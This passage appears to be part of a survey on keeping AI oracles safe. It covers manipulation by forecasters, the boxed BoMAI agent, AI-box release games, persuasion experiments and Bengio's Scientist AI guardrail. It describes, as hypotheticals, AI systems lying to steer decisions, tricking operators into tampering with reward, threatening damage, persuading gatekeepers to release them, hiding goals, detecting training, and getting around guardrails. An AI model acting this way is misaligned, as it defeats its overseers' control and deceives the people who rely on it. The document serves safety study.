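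Nobody can observe *q* directly, so the scorer has to estimate it from at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast under the same conditions. This is feasible for daily traffic but difficult for the failure of a particular bank. A more basic problem is that the honest forecast raises the chance of a run from 5% to 50%. A scoring rule can make the oracle tell the truth about what will happen after it speaks, but the regulator can't use the rule to judge whether the oracle should have spoken.

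An honest oracle may also have several accurate forecasts to choose from. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published, and under their nearly honest rules the oracle would still prefer one of the extremes. They suggest training it to have no preference. The developer holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, publishes the new forecast, observes the new outcome and repeats. In the first bank example, an oracle that began at 5% would move to 9.5%, then to about 13.6%, and gradually towards 50%. The oracle would never gain anything by steering depositors, but their reactions would still move both the forecast and the actual probability towards 50%.

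Ordinary training on historical data resembles this procedure, because the system's predictions cannot change events that have already happened. An oracle trained that way might never learn to manipulate. Hudson lists several ways the problem could still appear. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or generalise badly when it moves from historical data to a setting where it can affect the outcome. Competition could also favour manipulation without anybody intending it, if customers keep buying from whichever forecaster has the best record. Developers could also switch to other training methods later.

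### Asking what would happen under each choice

People can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a more specific question. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever an oracle puts the chance of a surge in Covid cases above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. No single probability can be right, because officials will prevent the surge if the forecast is above 50% and let it happen otherwise. But the oracle can correctly say that there will be a surge without distancing and none with it. Boeken and colleagues, who use this example, prove that if designers know only which variables can affect which others, they can be sure a correct forecast exists only when the question specifies everything through which the forecast could influence the outcome.

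Conditional questions give an oracle a new opportunity to manipulate, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. For example, a regulator might have to choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of saving the bank, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. An honest oracle would lead the regulator to choose A, and its expected squared error would be 0.25. If the oracle instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses B, for which the oracle's forecast of 25% is correct, and its expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The regulator doesn't discover the lie because plan A is never tried.

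Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more oracles and score each by how much more accurate it was than the others. An oracle then gains nothing by steering the regulator towards an easier forecast, because doing so helps its rivals just as much. Suppose there are two oracles, both lie about plan A, and the regulator believes the more hopeful forecast for each plan. Either oracle could tell the truth, get plan A chosen, and have an expected error 0.09 lower than the other's. Hudson proves that whenever no oracle can do better by changing its answer, the regulator chooses the best plan and every forecast for that plan is honest. In his experiments with a simple environment, training on this competitive score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

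Competing oracles have little reason to collude, since one can gain only what another loses. But the proof assumes that they all know the true probabilities and that their only goal is a high score. If they could all get a much larger reward by being released, as in the worst case that Armstrong and O'Rourke considered, their goals would no longer conflict.

### An agent whose episode ends when the door opens

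The designs so far control what an oracle says or how it earns its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), which extends a 2020 conference paper, describes a design that allows long conversations and uses the walls of a room to separate the reward from the outside world. The design is called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", where "myopic" means that it tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode.

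BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI receives zero reward for the remaining time. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power over the outside world can't increase them.

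The room has to block every other signal, so Cohen and colleagues describe a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. The design is a more elaborate version of Armstrong's bunker, with the gatekeeper locked inside.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it does this less and less over time, with the rate falling towards zero. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to consider a vast range of computable models of the world, but this mathematical ideal might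 guide practical designs.

### Why the room is not enough

The argument from the door shows that BoMAI has no real use for outside power. But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could mistakenly learn that outside power would increase them.

Suppose the operator types a reward of 0.6, which the computer stores in memory. BoMAI could conclude that its reward is the number the operator typed, or that it is whatever number the memory ends up holding, even if somebody changes it next week. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit every past observation. Under the second theory, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that will eventually change the 0.6 to 1.

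Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory during an episode. Each theory is a program with a limited workspace during an episode and an unlimited one between episodes. Its starting weight includes a factor of *β* raised to the power of the memory it needs during the episode, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is ½, each extra unit of memory halves this factor. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events during the episode, while one that treats the outside world as frozen can leave that work until afterwards.

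They call a theory "benign" if the rewards it describes do not depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode could cause. Their main safety theorem is

lim (*β* → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always uses a benign theory) = 1

Designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough, but no particular penalty makes it exactly 1.

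The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true description of BoMAI's situation. Nobody has proved this, but it is plausible, since keeping track of the room and the outside world sounds harder than keeping track of the room alone. However, the room contains an operator who remembers the outside world and talks about it, so even a benign theory has to represent a good deal of it.

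Cohen and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that had performed better than average and compared its size with the number of variables describing the task. Tasks with more variables generally needed larger networks, but the pattern was loose. A task with two variables used a network 20 units wide, while one with three variables used a network only 8 units wide. Two versions of a walking task each had 24 variables, yet one needed a width of 400 and the other 1,600. The comparison also tests a weaker claim than the theorem needs. A closer test would take one environment, add more of the world to it, and see whether the required memory always increased. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as a next step and do not claim to have settled the matter.

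### What "eventually" leaves unprotected

The theorem sets no bound on how many episodes BoMAI might need to settle on a benign theory, and the proof doesn't limit what BoMAI could do before then. In one early episode, a capable agent with the wrong theory could persuade its operator to do something irreversible in the outside world.

A harsher penalty may lengthen this period. It also reduces the initial weight BoMAI gives the true theory, which itself needs a fair amount of memory. The limit that Cohen and colleagues prove on BoMAI's need for its mentor weakens as that weight falls. Designers who want more certainty about the distant future may therefore have to accept a slower start.

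Cohen and colleagues can offer only an informal argument about the early episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, which a mentor could demonstrate many times. It would learn about the outside world much more slowly because it never observes that world directly. By the time it could make elaborate plans for the outside world, it should already have learned that they would earn it no reward.

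That order of learning is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing. A developer today would be more likely to start with a language model, which has already learned about the outside world in detail from its training text before anyone puts it in a room. It could make elaborate plans in its first episode, before the door has opened even once. The developer could train it on the rule about the door beforehand, but the theorem would not show whether it had learned the rule in time.

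Even after BoMAI settles on a benign theory, it still has a reason to give the operator convincing answers instead of correct ones, as any oracle trained by feedback does. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely correct this fault by trial and error, since BoMAI would have no goals in the outside world to protect. They worry more that it might demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage there. They doubt the threat would be credible, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could go home and do nothing.

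An operator who did nothing with BoMAI's answer would protect the outside world but waste the episode. If the operator acts on it, a mistaken cure could do great harm even though BoMAI had no incentive to affect anything outside the room. Cohen and colleagues propose a variant in which BoMAI earns its reward by improving the operator's forecasts of real events, so its answers have to inform the operator as well as convince. Another variant puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early.

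## Whether people can resist an oracle's persuasion

Until developers can reliably build an oracle that gains nothing from manipulating its readers, safety depends partly on how well those readers resist persuasion. The evidence comes from an informal role-play that began in 2002 and from recent experiments in which AI systems tried to change people's opinions.

### The AI-box role-play

In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a sealed computer with one text channel could safely hold an AI much more intelligent than any human. He expected such an AI to persuade someone to let it out, and they answered that they could always refuse. Since no such AI existed, he offered to play its part.

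One person plays the AI and the other plays the "gatekeeper", who can release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player pays a small sum if the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end. The gatekeepers Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both released the AI.

Those two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set:

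- The AI player cannot offer real rewards or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and cannot consult anyone during the game.
- If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer or tests the AI, the AI player decides what the result is.
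- Both players keep the conversation secret and publish only the outcome.

People later offered Yudkowsky stakes of thousands of dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five. He says he stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Others have repeated the game with less success. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the LessWrong member Tuxedage reported a win as the AI in 2013, after losing a game earlier that year. He lost two more later that month. He had tightened the rules so that gatekeepers could not ignore what the AI player wrote. Even so, he called wins by the AI "the exception rather than the norm", and he could find only one besides his own and Yudkowsky's. The AI player has won other games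 since, including the one in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

### What the games can show

In the games, two people who could not imagine any words that would make them open the box opened it for another human being. This is good evidence that such confidence is unreliable. A far more intelligent AI would presumably be at least as persuasive.

The AI-box experiments are much weaker evidence of how often real operators would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the gatekeepers had volunteered, and most players came from a small community that already took superintelligence seriously. A commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether such people lose because they are too willing to take arguments seriously.

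The secrecy makes the results harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was convinced, worn down or just curious to see what would happen. Yudkowsky wanted it so that nobody could read a transcript and decide that the same words wouldn't have worked on them. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage's AI later said that, on reflection, he no longer stood by the decision, but by then a real AI would already have been released.

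The game is easier for the gatekeeper than guarding a real oracle because the AI player is only human and usually has a few hours, while an oracle's operators might have to hold out for years. It is harder because the gatekeeper has less reason to resist, since giving in loses them a little money and endangers nobody. The rules also forbid or restrict testing a supposed cure, asking a colleague or shutting the machine down, which real operators could do.

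Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) relies on them more heavily. It cites his success and later repetitions as a reason not to let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. That may be a sensible precaution, but the games can't establish what that level is.

They also leave out the harm an oracle could do while still in its box. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine has not lost, even if a real AI could use the machine to escape.

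### How far AI can move opinions

Researchers can measure changes in belief more easily than escapes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues.

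The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved about 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Some participants instead read a fixed 200-word message from a model and could not reply. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The messages still moved readers by about seven points, so operators who read a single answer and then reset the oracle would avoid some of its influence but not most. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that conversation may be more persuasive than single messages, but finds that results vary with the model, the format and the subject.

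Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But in the conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasiveness rather than its cause. A developer who rewards an oracle for convincing people might therefore make it less accurate without intending to.

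It is hard to extrapolate from these models to an AGI. Across all of them, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with only 1.6 more points of persuasion, so scale alone might make future systems only slightly more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

### AI against expert persuaders

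*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

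The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies for the experiment and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

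| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

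Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of laypeople and debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7p.

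Most of this influence faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. Operators who can postpone a decision for months may therefore be able to reconsider it after most of an oracle's influence has faded, but waiting does not help with urgent questions or with irreversible decisions they have already carried out.

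Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Operators would be unwise to rely on their instincts to catch an oracle's false answers.

### Warnings, training and shorter answers

Unlike most participants in these experiments, an oracle's operators would know that it might try to manipulate them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested how much a warning helps. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short notice before talking to an AI about politics. The notice explained that people can instruct AI systems to persuade, and that such systems may present information selectively.

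The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but the researchers preregistered the experiments, committing to their main analyses in advance.

Some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this gave no significant extra protection. That is encouraging for operators, who would rarely know what a dishonest oracle wanted them to believe. However, even participants who knew what the AI was trying to do moved towards its position.

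Training may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who did an exercise in which they played a language model in training were less likely to go along with a persuasive AI. Their odds of doing so were 0.58 times those of the control group, so if half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The result was only just statistically significant, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

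A second AI can also watch the conversation and warn the user. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 participants in *LLM Wardens* and found that it more than halved a manipulative AI's success, but also made people somewhat less likely to follow good advice.

The best evidence on restricted output comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which compared an AI's persuasiveness with that of coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' pace, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters. The researchers attribute its usual advantage mainly to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation.

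The shorter, slower messages still kept about 70% of the AI's original effect. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it cannot show how much shortening the messages alone would reduce the effect. The researchers also did not test a limit as tight as the one in the 2012 proposal, which would restrict an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" and leave it no room to argue for its answer.

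Withholding information about the operators looks less promising. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information about participants, such as their existing views, and persuasion rose by only 0.4 points on average. An oracle might make better use of such information than these models did.

### Trained operators who can consult each other

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) argues that persuasion is more manageable than it first appears, because very few people need to talk directly to a confined AGI and its developers can screen and train them. The 2026 experiments offer slight support for choosing experts, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But even the better-informed participants were members of the public, not specialists.

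The argument from screening also assumes that access stays restricted. Companies now offer general-purpose chatbots to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that sold an oracle's answers that widely could not train everyone who read them, and the experiments on ordinary adults would then better represent those readers.

The experiments are only a rough guide to how easily an oracle could persuade a small team of operators, and they could overstate or understate the risk. People may give up a mild opinion about housing policy much more easily than a firm rule against connecting a machine to the internet. Operators can also check facts before acting, and may have no prior reason to side with the AI. But the systems in the experiments were much less capable than the AGI that worries Armstrong and Yudkowsky, and they had only minutes to persuade people. An average shift of 13 points is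 also little evidence of how the most persuadable member of a team would respond, and that person may be the only one who matters if any operator can act alone.

Consulting others should help, but its effect remains largely untested. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Orchinik and Rand faced the AI alone. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game in which the AI player would have to convince all or a majority of a committee, but left it to others to try.

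The choice between those two voting rules could matter a great deal. Suppose three reviewers judge a false answer independently, and each has an even chance of being convinced. The answer will convince all three one time in eight, but it will convince at least two of them half the time, so a majority vote would protect the team no better than a single reviewer.

Reviewers who read the same answer are unlikely to be fully independent. If they discuss it, one might point out a flaw the others had missed, or a convinced reviewer might win over the rest. Developers could preserve some independence by having each reviewer record a judgement before the discussion begins. Requiring unanimity would also protect against an employee who wants to free the AGI for ideological reasons. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* raises this danger, which would remain even if every reviewer could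 resist persuasion.

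## Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic Scientist AI

An oracle's readers would need less protection from persuasion if it had no reason to persuade them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, wants to train an oracle that never acquires such a reason. He calls it "Scientist AI", after an idealised scientist who tries only to understand the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument for its safety.

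Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom looked for ways to contain an oracle that might already have bad goals. Bengio instead wants to control the training so that the system is very unlikely to develop preferences about the world.

### Keeping intelligence and removing goals

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. The researchers think that removing any one of the three would prevent most of the danger, but they restrict both goals and actions as a precaution.

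Bengio and his co-authors define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A weather program trained to match the observed frequency of rain has no such preference. A program that loses twice as many points for missing a wet day as for missing a dry one has a preference, though a very weak and harmless one. On this definition, a system can be built to fit its data without favouring any particular future, so Yudkowsky's point that choosing correct answers is already a goal does not settle whether a question-answering system must have one.

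### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two main parts. A "world model" proposes theories about what caused the data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The theories are statements in ordinary or formal language, so people can read them.

Each theory gets a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it explains the data. If *θ* is a theory, *L* its length in bits and *D* the data, then

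*P*(*θ* | *D*) is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ × *P*(*D* | *θ*)

Every extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a complicated theory has to explain the data much better than a simple one to compete with it. To find the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x*, the system averages the predictions of all the theories:

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*θ* | *D*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver, and there are only two theories. Theory A is that the drug rarely harms anyone's liver. Theory B adds that it is toxic to people with a certain gene, which this patient has. B is three bits longer, so it starts with one-eighth of A's weight. But a trial of the drug produced some unexplained liver injuries, which are four times as likely under B as under A.

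| Theory | Starting weight | Relative fit to the data | Weight after the trial | Predicted risk to this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rarely harmful | 8 | 1 | 2/3 | 1% |
| B: toxic with the gene | 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 40% |

The weighted average risk is 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 40%, or 14%. A system that relied only on the better-supported theory, A, would report 1%. Ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence because a network that represents only one good explanation scores as well as one that represents several. If a second trial gave results ten times as likely under A, theory B's weight would fall to 1/21 and the estimated risk to about 2.9%.

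Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules. Similarly, the world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, whose accuracy would then depend more on computing power than on the supply of real data. Each question has a single correct probability, given the theories and the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues expect agents, by contrast, to become more dangerous as they gain computing power.

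### Learning from what people write

A language model first learns to predict human writing. Some of the writers lie, are mistaken or want power, so a model that imitates them may pick up their habits and goals.

Scientist AI would treat writing as evidence about the world. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is safe, the AI's training data would record as a fact only that the newspaper said so. "The bridge is safe" would be one hypothesis that might explain the report. Another might be that an engineer misled the reporter. Someone who asks whether the bridge is safe would get the probability that it is, not a prediction of what a newspaper would say. A claim itself would enter the data as a fact only if it had been directly measured, proved or computed.

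Most writing outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims that nobody has verified in this way. The system might therefore get little practice at distinguishing what is true from what people say. The 2026 paper addresses this by requiring the system always to consider the truth of a claim as one possible reason somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to work well as explanations, since a single fact can account for many people's reports, but they present this as an assumption that still needs testing. The assumption seems weakest where many people repeat the same mistake, because a false belief shared by a whole profession could explain its publications just as well as a true one.

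They also describe what the software that sorts facts from claims must do, but not an algorithm for doing it.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

The central rule of the 2026 design is that training must be "consequence-invariant". Developers may reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what its answers cause. The rule forbids training the system on users' approval. It also forbids choosing between saved versions by how accurate their published forecasts proved, because that could favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

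A system could steer events even if its predictions were accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a number rises or falls by one at each step, and whatever chance of a rise a predictor announces becomes the real chance, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. The predictor could push the number towards 5 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would still be correct.

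A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. Nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, so any pull towards 5 would be matched by an equal pull towards −5. It could still push the number towards zero, because changing the sign leaves zero unchanged. The protection depends on a harmful outcome having equally likely counterparts that are indistinguishable from it on the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how often real harms have them. They also expect a partly trained system to break the symmetry by accident, so they require only that the training process respect it.

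Scientist AI would have no memory of earlier questions, like an oracle that is reset after every answer. Users could also ask it about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect, which is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle.

### Three proposed uses

Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will speed up science. It could propose theories, estimate how likely each is, and work out which experiment would best distinguish them. In the drug example, it might suggest testing people with the gene separately. They argue that none of this requires an agent, because people can run the experiment. They worry that a system searching for informative experiments might find ways to tamper with the results, so they would phrase its questions to rule that out.

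Scientist AI could also serve as a "guardrail" for AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would stop a medical agent from prescribing the drug at an estimated risk of 14% but allow the prescription after the second trial. Averaging across theories is especially useful here because a theory that isn't the most likely one can still raise the estimate above the limit.

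Scientist AI would also check its own answers. In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. A guardrail that blocked any answer that at least doubled the odds could still let through ten answers that each raised them by half, and together these might multiply the odds by about 58. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as a separate condition that developers would have to establish.

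*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions whether a guardrail can work at all, presenting theorems under which a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful AI. Bengio's 2025 plan had already required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent could not easily get around it. But the critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, when the trusted system has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run. One possible answer is that the agent has learned to carry out long tasks, which Scientist AI has not, but a company would still have to pay for two advanced systems to get the work of one.

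The third use is research into safer and more capable AI, including superintelligence, which Bengio considers particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. This use would keep the restriction on acting but loosen the one on self-improvement, because researchers could build a successor designed by Scientist AI. They might be unable to check the design, and would then have to trust it.

### Whether a predictor could contain an agent

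A system that predicts the world well has to predict the agents in it. In their 2023 work on conditioning predictive models, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous even if the predictor had no goals of its own. For example, someone hoping for a solution to alignment might ask the predictor for a research paper from ten years in the future. If it predicted that a hostile AI would be writing such papers by then, it might produce what that AI would write.

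Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because its users would ask it whether a statement is true rather than what a future author will say. It could model a liar without lying, much as a detective can work out what a suspect is planning. Bengio and colleagues add that an honest system would raise its estimate of harm if the evidence pointed to a malicious agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

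It is harder to rule out that training might accidentally produce a network with a hidden goal of its own. Such a network could answer most questions accurately and underestimate harm only when that helped its plan. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their overall error. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

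The theorem is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm, and that *R* should be tiny because a serious plan would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

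They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration shows how much the result depends on it. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had learned to treat flattery as harmless, that alone might cause all 10,000 errors, and the relevant fraction would be one in a million.

Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could train many predictors, select those with similar overall error and search them for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that *R* was not small, but finding none would not prove that *R* was small. The search could also miss a network that behaves differently during training. In a separate experiment, researchers at LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, found that existing language models can recognise two kinds of random noise in their own internal activity. Developers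 use one kind during training and sometimes add the other when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell from the noise whether it is being trained.

Scientist AI would also write out the intermediate claims behind its more careful answers and estimate the probability of each. A false reassurance would have to be consistent with the other claims, and people could inspect the reasoning. This check works only for knowledge the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain knowledge it never expresses, and that they have only partly solved this problem, known as "eliciting latent knowledge".

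Their theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it might not apply if a false warning of an attack started a war.

### Asking again and again

A person can turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. A thief might ask which of ten emails is most likely to make a bank employee reveal a password, send that one, and report the employee's reply. The system's lack of memory would not prevent this, because the thief would supply the history each time. A simple program could do the thief's part much faster.

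Bengio and colleagues discuss this danger and propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that judges whether each question or answer is too risky. Somebody who stole the system could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also call for security around the system, and for laws and treaties, because they don't think technical measures will be enough.

The 2026 safety argument excludes both misuse and agents that developers build around the predictor, although Bengio and colleagues expect people to build such agents. In their design, ordinary code that people can inspect would decide when to search the web or use a tool, and the predictor would only supply probabilities. This should make the agent's goals easier to find than if they were encoded in a network's weights. But the combined system would no longer be an oracle, and its safety would depend on goals that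 somebody had written down, which brings back the problem of specifying Friendliness.

### Too many theories to average

The drug example has two theories, but a real question could have far more than any computer could examine. The 2025 paper uses the example of wet grass. Estimating how likely grass is to be wet after rain is easy, but to work out from wet grass whether it has rained, the system must also consider snow, sprinklers and every combination of other causes. With 50 possible causes, each present or absent, there are more than a million billion combinations.

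Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the average without computing it in full. Most of the computation would happen during training, so the network could answer individual questions quickly. It could spend longer on difficult ones by generating explanations and checking whether they changed its estimate. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialised subjects, using networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

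A network could also fail to find an important theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where the only way to be sure of finding them all is to visit every spot. This matters most for the guardrail. If the world model had not found theory B, the system would estimate the risk to the patient at 1%, and the guardrail would approve the drug.

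They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least does not overlook those. They would also measure the network's likely error and make the guardrail stricter when the error is large. That should help with theories the network has found but weighted badly, though it may help less with a theory the network has missed, since the network could be confidently wrong. Even a perfect average over theories might also underestimate a danger that has left no trace in the data.

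### Competing with systems that act

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero on 3 June 2025, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its early backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Gates Foundation was also supporting it by January 2026, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

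This is not enough to train a system as large as the leading companies' models. Bengio told reporters at the launch that LawZero would first demonstrate the method using open-source models, hoping to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. The 2025 plan has a short-term stage, in which researchers adapt an existing language model to serve as a guardrail, and a long-term stage, in which they train Scientist AI from scratch. The short-term version would offer weaker assurances because its starting model would already have learned to imitate people.

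In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources to the project. LawZero (2026) said it would use them to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The 2026 paper's case for the design is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues list tests of its main assumptions as future work.

Even if the design works, companies may prefer agents because agents are more profitable. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system built around Scientist AI could still run searches, call other programs and gather information, so a predictor without goals need not be passive. But they allow it to use tools only to improve its predictions, and they rule out training it on the effects of its actions. Developers of ordinary agents can let them attempt millions of tasks and reward whatever succeeds. A developer of Scientist AI could not use that method, and nobody yet knows how much less capable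 the system would be as a result.

Bengio does not expect the design to win the competition on its own. The 2025 paper calls for international coordination and suggests that countries might agree to it more readily if a safer system could provide many of the same benefits. In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he urged companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI.

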